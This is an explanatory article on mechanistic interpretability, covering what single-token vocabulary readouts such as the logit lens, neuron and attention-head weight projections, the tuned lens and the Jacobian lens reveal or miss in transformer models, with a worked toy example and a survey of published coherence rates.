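# Transformer functions that single-token vocabulary readouts cannot express

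## What is a single-token vocabulary readout, and in what sense can it fail?

A single-token vocabulary readout is a ranked list of words and word fragments that researchers use to work out what some internal part of a language model does. They take a vector from that part, convert it into one score for each entry in the model's vocabulary, and look at the highest-scoring entries. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list headed by *pancakes*, *coffee* and *bread*, from which a researcher would infer that the vector has to do with breakfast. The method takes little compute, its basic forms need no extra training, and it has become standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

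But many parts of a language model do things that no single word in the vocabulary describes. Some track how far along the text is. Others control which earlier words the model draws on, carry the fact that a noun was plural, or make the final prediction more or less confident. For such a part, the list may be unreadable, or it may be readable but unrelated to what the part does. Why this happens depends on how a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, turns text into scores. Researchers did much of the detailed work on individual components before 2025, using GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by present standards.

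### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Many words have no token of their own. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", so a list of single tokens from that model can contain only pieces of the word.

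An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, 768 in the smallest GPT-2. From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward block), and each block computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. For one position,

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l},$$

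where $a^l$ is the output of attention at layer $l$ and $f^l$ that of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their whole analysis on this addition. The stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and every output so far, so one can take it apart again into the contributions of single components. Whatever a component has written stays in the stream until some later component cancels it.

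An MLP consists of neurons. Neuron $j$ has an input vector $k_j$, which determines when it becomes active, and an output vector $v_j$, which is the direction it adds to the stream:

$$f = \sum_j s_j v_j, \qquad s_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot x),$$

with $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, trace this picture of a neuron as a "key" with a "value" attached to work by Mor Geva and co-authors from 2021. Many newer models compute the activation $s_j$ with an additional gating matrix, but the neuron still writes along one fixed direction, and the text only changes how much of it.

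Attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. It computes a score $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ for the current position $i$ (the query) and an earlier position $j$ (the key), and a softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The OV circuit determines what the head copies, and the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position $i$. If one head makes both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay* more likely, it must also make *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind* more likely, because the output of its OV circuit depends on *keep* and not on the word from which the head is attending. Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" in small models.

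At the end the model normalises the last vector of the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(x^{L}).$$

GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Only this final conversion to token probabilities requires the residual stream to align with the vocabulary.

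### The three basic readouts

The oldest of the readouts is the logit lens. It applies the model's own last step too early, to the stream after some middle layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{l}).$$

Rai and colleagues credit the logit lens to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. It is based on the idea that each layer refines a provisional guess about the next token, so one can watch the guess improve. Researchers soon applied the same formula to the outputs of single attention and MLP blocks before the model adds them to the residual stream. The results vary considerably between models. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the top token in more than half of the early layers is often the input token. Later methods, including the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, correct for the remaining layers before computing the scores.

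The other two readouts start from weights, so nobody has to run the model on any text. For a neuron one multiplies its output vector by the unembedding:

$$W_U\, v_j.$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated each MLP output as an additive update to a distribution over the vocabulary, split the update into the contributions of single output vectors, and reported that these often promote concepts a person can recognise. They also used the lists of promoted tokens to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, which is evidence that for some neurons the list describes what the neuron does to the text.

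For an attention head the corresponding object is a table with a row and a column for every token:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E.$$

Read from right to left, the formula takes a token's embedding, passes it through the head's OV circuit, and scores the result against the vocabulary. This gives a table whose entry for source token $a$ and output token $b$ is the amount by which the head raises $b$'s score when it attends fully to $a$. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so here too people look at the largest ones. Elhage and colleagues derived the formula for toy models with attention and no MLPs. In a single-layer model, it describes the head completely, apart from biases and normalisation, which they set aside. In a deeper model, the head's input also contains what earlier layers have added, so the raw embedding $W_E$ accounts for only part of it.

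In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to all the main weights of GPT-2, including the input vectors of neurons and the QK circuits. For QK circuits, the readout lists pairs of tokens that attend to each other. In GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, one head in layer 16 yields pairs such as *Chennai* and *Mumbai* or *Scotland* and *Ireland*. They picked the heads they show by hand, so the examples show that legible heads exist, but not how common they are. They left out normalisation when projecting weights, arguing that it changes the size of an update but not its direction. They kept it for activations, where it made the lists easier to read.

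### Direct and indirect effect

All three formulas leave something out. Suppose a component adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream. The later layers take the altered stream as their input, so their outputs change as well. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the total change in the logits is

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} = W_U\,\delta \;+\; W_U \sum_{k} \Delta g_k ,$$

where $\Delta g_k$ is the change that $\delta$ causes in the output of later component $k$. The first term is the direct effect: it goes down the residual stream to the unembedding and passes through nothing on the way. The sum is the indirect effect. A weight projection measures the first term and no more. For a neuron in the last layer this hardly matters, since no further layer follows. In the middle of a deep network dozens of layers follow, and the formula gives no reason to expect that the first term will be the larger one.

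The logit lens has a similar limit. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

### A worked example

In this example, a model without normalisation has a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of four tokens: *red*, *blue*, *purple* and *the*. The first two entries of the stream hold colour, and the unembedding gives the third zero weight. The text so far contains *red*, with the vector (1, 0, 0), and *blue*, with the vector (0, 1, 0). The model must now predict the token after a third position, whose vector is (0, 0, −2).

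An MLP neuron at that third position has the output vector (0, 0, 1). If the neuron doesn't fire, the vector stays the same. If it fires with activation 4, it adds (0, 0, 4) and the vector becomes (0, 0, 2).

The next layer has an attention head. Its query is the third entry of the current position, and its key is the first entry of an earlier position minus the second, which gives +1 for *red* and −1 for *blue*. For simplicity, the head ignores its own position. When the neuron is silent, the attention scores are −2 for *red* and +2 for *blue*, so the softmax weights are 0.018 and 0.982. When the neuron is active, the scores change sign and the two weights swap. The head's OV circuit then copies the two colour entries from the positions it attends to, multiplied by five. The resulting logits are as follows.

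| Token | Unembedding row | Score in the neuron's readout | Final logit, neuron silent | Final logit, neuron active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red* | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 4.91 |
| *blue* | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4.91 | 0.09 |
| *purple* | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| *the* | (−1, −1, 0) | 0 | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The neuron raises the probability of *red* from under 1 per cent to about 86 per cent, but its readout is four zeros. Its effect is entirely indirect. We can check this with a technique that Elhage and colleagues use, fixing the attention weights at their values from an earlier run, in this case the one where the neuron was silent. Switching the neuron on then changes no logit. When the attention weights are free to change, switching it on moves the gap between *red* and *blue* from −4.82 to +4.82.

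The head's token-to-token OV table gives *red* a score of 5 when the source is *red*, and *blue* a score of 5 when the source is *blue*, so one would correctly call it a copying head. But which colour it copies depends on the neuron and the QK circuit, and the OV table represents neither. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of interaction Q-composition, where an earlier component changes a later head's query. (K-composition is the equivalent for keys.) They point out that a chain of two OV circuits collapses into one larger copying operation with its own token-to-token table, whereas an influence on the attention pattern does not reduce to any such table.

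Real models have room for dimensions like the third one here. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices of larger models were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, leaving most of the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained several models of the smallest GPT-2 size from scratch and measured the angle between the scores that each block's output produces and the model's final logits. The angle was 75 to 96 degrees for attention outputs in all twelve layers. For MLP outputs, it stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55 degrees.

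Oskin also tested whether the angle matters. Rotating the vectors that heads copy by 10 degrees towards the readout did 64 times as much damage to the model's predictions as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, so that nothing mixed across positions, the ratio fell to 1.05. His explanation is that attention averages over many positions, which would blend the model's guesses together if it happened along directions the unembedding is sensitive to. These results come from small models in a single-author preprint, and the ratio shrank to 16 for rotations of 40 degrees. Also, a block at a right angle to the final logits does little to promote the eventual answer directly, but it can still score other tokens very highly and so produce a readable list.

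### Lost, illegible or misleading

"The readout cannot express this function" can mean several things, and arguments about readouts often slide from one to another.

In the strictest sense, a readout fails when it loses information, so that two different vectors produce identical scores. This happens with the toy neuron because the third column of its unembedding is all zeros. It is rare in real models. The unembedding of the smallest GPT-2 maps 768 numbers to 50,257, and as long as the matrix has full rank, different inputs give different outputs and one can solve for the input exactly. No direction is then exactly perpendicular to all 50,257 token directions. Dar and colleagues state that this requires a vocabulary at least as large as the residual stream is wide and an embedding matrix with full rank.

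The logit lens discards the overall length of the vector and the average of its entries, because LayerNorm removes both. GPT-2's blocks normalise the stream in the same way before they use it, so the later layers cannot use either quantity.

Suppose the third column of the toy unembedding holds small numbers in place of zeros: 0.01 for *red*, −0.02 for *blue*, 0.03 for *purple* and 0 for *the*. The neuron still writes (0, 0, 4), which now gives these tokens scores of 0.04, −0.08, 0.12 and 0. The amount it wrote can be recovered from the scores, because subtracting 0.6 times the scores of *red* and *blue* from the score of *purple* and dividing by 0.036 gives 4. But people reading the list look at the top token, *purple*, and don't do this calculation.

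A second and much more common failure is that the full set of scores preserves the information but no short list of them conveys it. Dar and colleagues ran into this when they looked for the best way to translate weights that take input from the residual stream. They converted pairs of vectors into vocabulary scores, using the embedding matrix for one vector and its exact inverse for the other. This preserves the inner product of the two vectors perfectly when all the scores are kept. When they kept only the top 1,000 scores, in a test on 300 random vectors, the similarity to the true inner products dropped to 0.10, where 1 is perfect. The plain transpose of the embedding matrix, which is not an exact inverse, kept 0.83, so they used it instead, although the exact inverse did better for longer lists.

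The readout loses more information along some directions than others. Rai and colleagues describe how Cancedda (2024) decomposed the unembedding into directions ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The strong directions dominate a logit-lens readout, and what a model stores along the weak ones barely shows up in it, like the third dimension in the toy example.

Whether a readout is legible also depends on the reader. Another head that Dar and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, in layer 19, pairs *R* with *senal*, *G* with *vernment* and *F* with *ruary*. Each pair joins the first consonant of a word to its last token (arsenal, government, February), but the pairs look meaningless to a reader who doesn't notice this. Someone who saw only the last tokens might well have judged the head incoherent.

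In the third failure, by contrast, the list is easy to interpret but does not describe what the component does, which makes the failure harder to notice. A reader who saw *purple* and *red* at the top of the toy neuron's list could label it a colour neuron that favours purple. The neuron's direct effect widens the gap between *red* and *blue* by 0.12. Its indirect effect on that gap, which decides the output, is 9.64, and *purple* gains almost nothing.

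Any set of 50,257 scores has a highest one, so a readout gives top tokens for a random direction as well as for a trained neuron. If the random direction's scores behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would be a little over four standard deviations above the average, so a high top score can arise by chance. Related tokens also tend to have similar vectors, so even a random list may contain a few words that seem to belong together. Evidence about a component's function therefore has to come from what its top tokens share and from a comparison with what random directions give, not from the fact that it has top tokens.

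Even a coherent list of tokens is, as Rai and colleagues put it, correlational. To find out what a component does, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, they remove the component's output and measure what changes. Many substitute an average output, or one taken from another text, because the model may never encounter a vector of zeros in normal use. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Path patching restricts the copied value to a chosen route through the network, which lets researchers measure direct and indirect effects separately.

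Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens to the layer-20 state at the word *Tower* in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The lens ranked *France* first and *Paris* third. When they copied that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's prediction changed from *Rome* to *Paris*.

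## What share of neurons and attention heads give a coherent token list?

Published figures range from under 4 per cent to over 60 per cent. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Two studies of the same model, with the same lead author, found rates close to zero on one measure and around half on another. All the counts below use plain weight projections, and none covers a model newer than 2024.

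### Neuron lists read by people

Geva and colleagues made the most direct count in 2022. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. Graduate students in language processing read the 30 top-scoring tokens for each of the 280 neurons and noted any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One GPT-2 list includes *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda* and *sushi*, and another includes *which*, *whose*, *whom* and *wherein*.

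The students connected 36.7 per cent of the tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 55.1 per cent in WikiLM, or on average about 11 and 17 of each neuron's 30 tokens. These averages don't show what share of neurons had a pattern. Neither does the average number of patterns per neuron, 1.1 in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, because a few neurons with several patterns could make up for others with none.

For comparison, Geva and colleagues drew ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones and looked for patterns in their token lists. They found patterns covering 16 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2 and 22.7 per cent in WikiLM, or about half a pattern per vector. So if one pattern were enough to call a neuron coherent, many random vectors would count as coherent too.

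The kind of pattern distinguishes neurons from random vectors better than the total share of tokens that fit any pattern. In GPT-2, patterns of meaning covered 24.9 per cent of the neurons' tokens but only 4 per cent of the random vectors' tokens. In WikiLM, the random vectors gave no patterns of meaning or grammar. Their only patterns were names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary.

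The rate also varied by layer, from about 20 to 65 per cent in GPT-2 and from 40 to 70 per cent in WikiLM. Some of that variation may be noise, since each layer's figure rests on ten neurons. Geva and colleagues think their totals are too low. The students needed 8.5 minutes per neuron on average, many tokens were rare words or fragments, and some patterns took special knowledge to recognise, such as a list of European villages near rivers. But readers also found patterns in the random vectors, where the model has none.

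### Do the promoted tokens fit the text that activates the neuron?

A neuron's token list can be readable and still have little to do with the text that activates the neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two are related in WikiLM, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. For each neuron, they found the training passage that activated it most strongly. They then checked whether the top token in the readout of the neuron's output vector was the next word of that passage.

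Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11, to 3.5 per cent. A random guess from the vocabulary would be right 0.0004 per cent of the time, so the upper-layer rate is thousands of times better than chance, but more than 96 per cent of neurons still fail the test. The test is strict because it allows only one token and one passage per neuron.

Geva and colleagues therefore examined the 100 neurons whose readouts were most concentrated on a single token, 97 of which are in layers 11 to 16. They took the 50 passages that activated each one most strongly, and for 46 of the neurons at least one passage continued with the neuron's top token. The share of matching passages varies widely among these 46. One neuron in layer 15 promotes *part*, and 92 per cent of its passages continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". Another promotes *jail*, and only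 two of its 50 passages continue with that word.

In the 2022 annotation of the same model, readers connected at least 40 per cent of the top tokens in every layer to a pattern, including in the ten layers where agreement is close to zero. In those ten layers, then, a researcher can learn almost nothing from a fairly readable list about which word comes next when the neuron is most active.

Neurons in the lower layers do respond to recognisable patterns. For every one of 160 sampled neurons, experts found at least one pattern that recurred in three or more of the 25 passages that activated it most strongly. In the lower layers these patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in *substitutes*, and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The 2020 paper suggests that lower layers may not use the same vector space as the output vocabulary, in which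 case the unembedding is the wrong way to convert their vectors into tokens.

Dar and colleagues made a looser version of the same comparison for GPT-2 medium. They projected each neuron's input and output vectors into the vocabulary and compared the two lists of 100 tokens. In about 5 per cent of neurons, the lists shared at least 15 tokens. Two lists drawn at random from 50,257 tokens would share 0.2 tokens on average. The neurons they display come from this 5 per cent, so these examples, like their hand-picked heads, are not a random sample. The 5 per cent also doesn't measure how many neurons give coherent lists, since a neuron that responds to one topic and promotes words from another would fail the test even if both lists were readable.

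### Measuring the whole set of scores

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons. Reading all their token lists at 8.5 minutes per neuron would take about 14,000 hours. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) uses statistics that a computer can calculate for every neuron and that cover the whole vocabulary rather than only the top of the list.

Let $z_t$ be the cosine between a neuron's output vector and token $t$'s row of the unembedding, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these values over all $N$ tokens. Then

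$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each token's distance from the mean, which gives outliers great weight, so it is high when a small group of tokens lies far from the rest. The sign of the skew shows which side that group is on.

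Gurnee and colleagues separate three types of neuron by how their scores are distributed across the vocabulary. A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew, because it raises the scores of a small set of tokens and leaves the others roughly unchanged. One example raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew. One example lowers tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers another, and together these parts cover most of the tokens, so its scores have high variance. The example given separates tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't.

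Suppose the scores of a 50,000-token vocabulary follow a normal distribution, and a neuron raises 300 related tokens by eight standard deviations. The kurtosis becomes about 15 and the skew 1.9. Lowering those tokens by the same amount gives the same kurtosis but a skew of −1.9. If the neuron instead raises half the vocabulary by two standard deviations and lowers the other half by two, the kurtosis falls to 1.7, and only the variance, now five times as large as in the original distribution, reveals the neuron's effect.

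The same arithmetic shows that kurtosis and a human reader can disagree. If the neuron raises only four tokens by eight standard deviations, they will almost certainly take the first four places on the list and meet the students' four-token minimum, but the kurtosis is 3.3, hardly different from noise. Kurtosis also doesn't measure whether the tokens are related, so 300 tokens with nothing in common give the same value, 15, as 300 tokens that are all years. To find out what the tokens share, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests based on labels such as "all capitals" or "contains a digit". Each test measures how much of the variance disappears when the tokens are split by the label. For the 300 year tokens, the right label would account for 28 per cent.

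Suppression and partition neurons are hard to recognize from the top of a token list alone. The tokens that a suppression neuron affects most are at the bottom, and those at the top may be unrelated. The top 30 tokens of a partition neuron might all begin with a space and have nothing else in common. The 2022 annotation used only top-scoring tokens, so it could have missed structure in neurons of both types.

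Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics for five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting points. Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about halfway through the network, then the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons near the very end. This pattern appears in all five copies and largely holds in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia results matter because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could have produced the pattern artificially. The results are reported as percentiles for each layer, so they show a trend with depth but don't give an overall share.

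A clear suppression list can still mislead readers about when the neuron acts. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is much more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they combine with neurons promoting years to produce a better-calibrated estimate. By contrast, the neuron with the smallest variance in GPT-2 medium barely changes any token's score directly and seems to adjust the model's confidence instead.

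The same paper reports that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons are "universal", a measure based on activations rather than token lists. Gurnee and colleagues ran the differently initialised models on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons that became active on the same text. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation with neurons in the other models exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed, a little over 1 per cent, and in GPT-2 small 4.16 per cent did. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. A neuron can have a clear token list without having a counterpart in another model, so the share of readable neurons could be higher than the share of universal ones.

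### Attention heads

For heads, the most systematic count comes from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method, MAPS, starts from the token-to-token OV table. They collected pairs of single tokens for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital, a verb and its past tense, or a word and its first letter. A head's score for relation $R$ is the share of pairs it gets right:

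$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\,\right],$$

where $D_R$ is the set of pairs and $m_s$ holds the table's scores for source token $s$. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models. They say that a head implements a relation if the score reaches 15 per cent. With the 43 country–capital pairs available for GPT-2, seven capitals are enough. They also look for suppression by reversing the sign of the table.

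In five of the six models, Elhelo and Geva first passed each embedding through the model's first MLP block, which brings it closer to what later heads receive. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2, 250 of 1,200 heads (21 per cent) matched at least one relation. To check whether similar token vectors alone could produce such matches, they replaced the heads with random matrices that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones in each layer. Five of these matched a relation in GPT-2 xl, and none did in the other models.

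The heads also do what their tables suggest, at least in some models. When Elhelo and Geva switched off the 75 highest-scoring capital-city heads in Pythia 12B, its accuracy on capitals fell from 97 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Switching off random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95 per cent. In Llama-3.1 70B, switching off 118 capital-city heads cut accuracy on capitals from 84 to 29 per cent, but switching off 133 official-language heads only lowered accuracy on countries' official languages from 96 to 90 per cent.

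The other 950 heads in GPT-2 xl may implement relations missing from the list, so Elhelo and Geva also ran an open-ended search in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they took the 30 source tokens whose vectors the OV circuit stretches most, listed the five highest-scoring output tokens for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62 per cent of the 2,224 heads. For example, one Pythia head maps *week* to *month* and *month* to *year*, and another connects medical terms to parts of the body.

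Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80 per cent of cases about whether there was a pattern. In 87 per cent of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern the students couldn't see. If that sample is representative, about 17 of the 62 percentage points are false alarms, and adding back the few patterns GPT-4o missed gives roughly 47 per cent of heads with a pattern that a person can recognise. Elhelo and Geva report the random-matrix check only for the predefined relations, so it is not known how often GPT-4o would describe a pattern in noise.

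Elhelo and Geva note that MAPS covers only the OV circuit, and only operations that can be written as pairs of single tokens, so it would probably miss idioms and anything to do with position. The missing QK circuit can greatly change what a head does. For one head in GPT-2 small, the table copies 88 per cent of the test names correctly. The head's output does so for only 23 per cent when the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name, and for 92 per cent when the prompt is made of repeated names. The table is the same for both prompts, but the head attends to the name by different amounts.

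### Why the percentages differ

| What was counted | Model | Judge and threshold | Share | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-30 tokens in a pattern (Geva and colleagues, 2022) | GPT-2 small, 120 neurons | Students; at least 4 tokens | 36.7% of tokens | 16% |
| The same | WikiLM, 160 neurons | The same | 55.1% of tokens | 22.7% |
| Top token continues the strongest passage (Geva and colleagues, 2020) | WikiLM, all 16 layers | Exact match | Near 0% in layers 1–10, then up to 3.5% | 0.0004% |
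| Input and output lists overlap (Dar and colleagues) | GPT-2 medium | At least 15 of 100 tokens | About 5% of neurons | 0.2 shared tokens expected |
| Heads matching a listed relation (Elhelo and Geva) | GPT-2 xl, 1,200 heads | 15% of pairs in the top 10 | 21% | 0.4% |
| The same | Llama-3.1 70B, 5,120 heads | 15% of pairs in the top 25 | At most 6% | 0% |
| Heads with any describable pattern (Elhelo and Geva) | GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, 2,224 heads | GPT-4o | 62% | None reported |

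The figure for Llama-3.1 70B is an upper limit because it assumes that no head appears under more than one relation. Elhelo and Geva give the number of heads for each relation, and these add up to 326 with suppression included, or 6.4 per cent of all heads. The list of relations is about the same length for every model, but Llama-3.1 70B has more than four times as many heads as GPT-2 xl and may not need four times as many for a relation such as capital cities. The lower share therefore does not show that heads in larger models are that much less readable.

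The share also depends on which unit is projected. Geva and colleagues projected the complete output of each MLP block. Excluding patterns of punctuation and very common words such as *the*, readers could assign only 11.8 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2 and 19.7 per cent in WikiLM to a pattern, less than for random vectors. Counting those patterns as coherent raises the shares to 46 and 39.4 per cent, which roughly quadruples the figure for GPT-2 and doubles it for WikiLM.

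The choice of which entries to list can also affect the result. Dar and colleagues took the largest entries anywhere in a head's table. Elhelo and Geva object that tokens with long vectors, or a single source token, can fill such a list, so they choose the source tokens first. For GPT-2 xl, the lists from the two procedures overlap by an average of 1 per cent.

The length of the token list should depend on the model's vocabulary. Llama-3.1 has at least 11 tokens for *love*, counting capitals, leading spaces and translations such as *amour*, while GPT-2 has three. A list of ten tokens from Llama-3.1 could therefore contain only variants of one word, so Elhelo and Geva used 25.

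The share depends heavily on the layer in every study that reports results by layer. GPT-4o described a pattern in 60 to 96 per cent of heads in the middle and upper layers, and in 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last ones. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features for later layers to use, and that translating the early layers' vectors before projecting them might improve coverage.

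Finally, the random baselines differ in strictness. The random vectors in the 2022 annotation have the right scale, but their entries are independent. Real output vectors may be concentrated in certain regions of the residual stream, and if related tokens cluster there, any direction in the region will give a fairly coherent list. The random matrices in MAPS have a similar weakness. A real head in GPT-2 xl passes information through only 64 dimensions, while a random matrix of the same size uses all 1,600.

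A stricter comparison would randomly mix the output vectors of a layer's real neurons. The mixtures would stay in the same region but no longer correspond to individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's neurons in this way when they measured the universality of activations. Doing the same for token lists would show whether coherence belongs to single neurons or to the region as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest repeating their experiments on sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions found by training a second network to reconstruct the model's activations using only a few directions at a time. A coherence rate for those features would have yet another denominator, because the researcher chooses how many to train.

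## How much of the unreadable remainder do better lenses recover?

Some incoherent token lists may come from decoding a vector with the wrong matrix. The unembedding fits the vectors of the last layer, but a middle layer may store the same concept along a different direction, which later layers then convert. Multiplying the middle-layer vector by the unembedding skips that conversion. Geva and colleagues (2020) and Elhelo and Geva (2024) suspected that this explained some of their poor results in early layers.

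Researchers have since built lenses that supply the missing conversion. The Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, produces readable token lists in a stretch of middle layers where the logit lens mostly produces fragments. Its lists are still noise in roughly the first third of the network. Even in the middle layers, a short list of tokens accounts for only a small part of each activation.

### The tuned lens

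Nora Belrose and co-authors introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer $l$ it has a matrix $A_l$ and a bias vector $b_l$, which it applies before the model's usual last step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l x^{l} + b_l).$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the next token from a middle layer better than the logit lens does, but this training also makes it less useful for seeing the model's intermediate steps.

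Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer *red*, the tuned lens ranks *red* first from 38% of the network's depth onwards and never ranks *Mars* first.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix changes almost nothing. When the researchers removed the lens's bias, its readouts nearly matched the logit lens's. Since the bias is the same for every input, the improvement in predictions at these depths provides no information about the particular text.

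### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is calculated from the model's own derivatives instead of being trained to predict its output. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ would change the final-layer vector at position $t'$. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(x^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,x^{l}).$$

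If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble pretraining data. Within each text, it covers every source position, paired with itself and with each later position. The average includes later positions because a vector can make a word more likely several tokens from now without affecting the next token. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the way one particular text uses the concept. Ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat both older lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

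A plain weight projection of a neuron, $W_U v_j$, measures only its direct effect. Projecting through the J-lens, $W_U J_l v_j$, adds the average indirect effect through later layers, as far as a linear approximation can capture it.

The plain readout of the toy neuron in the worked example was four zeros. The neuron writes (0, 0, 4), which makes an attention head switch from *blue* to *red*. Whether the neuron is silent or active, a small increase in the third entry of the stream raises the final vector's first entry by 0.18 per unit and lowers its second by the same amount. The neuron's J-lens scores are therefore 0.71 for *red*, −0.71 for *blue* and zero for the other two tokens. These scores identify the right colours but understate the true changes, which are 4.82 and −4.82, because a derivative measures only the local slope and the softmax is nearly flat in both states and steep between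 them.

The correction works here because the neuron always raises the same word. If a neuron made a head attend to the most recent noun, it would raise a different word in each text, and averaging would spread its effect over thousands of tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tried a version of the lens that holds attention weights fixed. This version would give the toy neuron four zeros again, but on Sonnet 4.5 it performed about as well as the standard one, so most of what the lens recovers in their tests probably doesn't depend on steering attention.

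### Where the lists become readable

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens scores are distributed much like random noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the top tokens often name concepts that appear in neither the input nor the next word, and the same concept tends to stay near the top over several positions. In the last few layers, the top tokens shift to predictions of the next token.

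The J-lens can show the intermediate results of a calculation in the middle layers. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" on Claude Opus 4.5, its top token is 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Replacing the model's representation of 21 with that of another number changed the answer accordingly, but only around layer 71. For 42, the replacement worked around layer 79.

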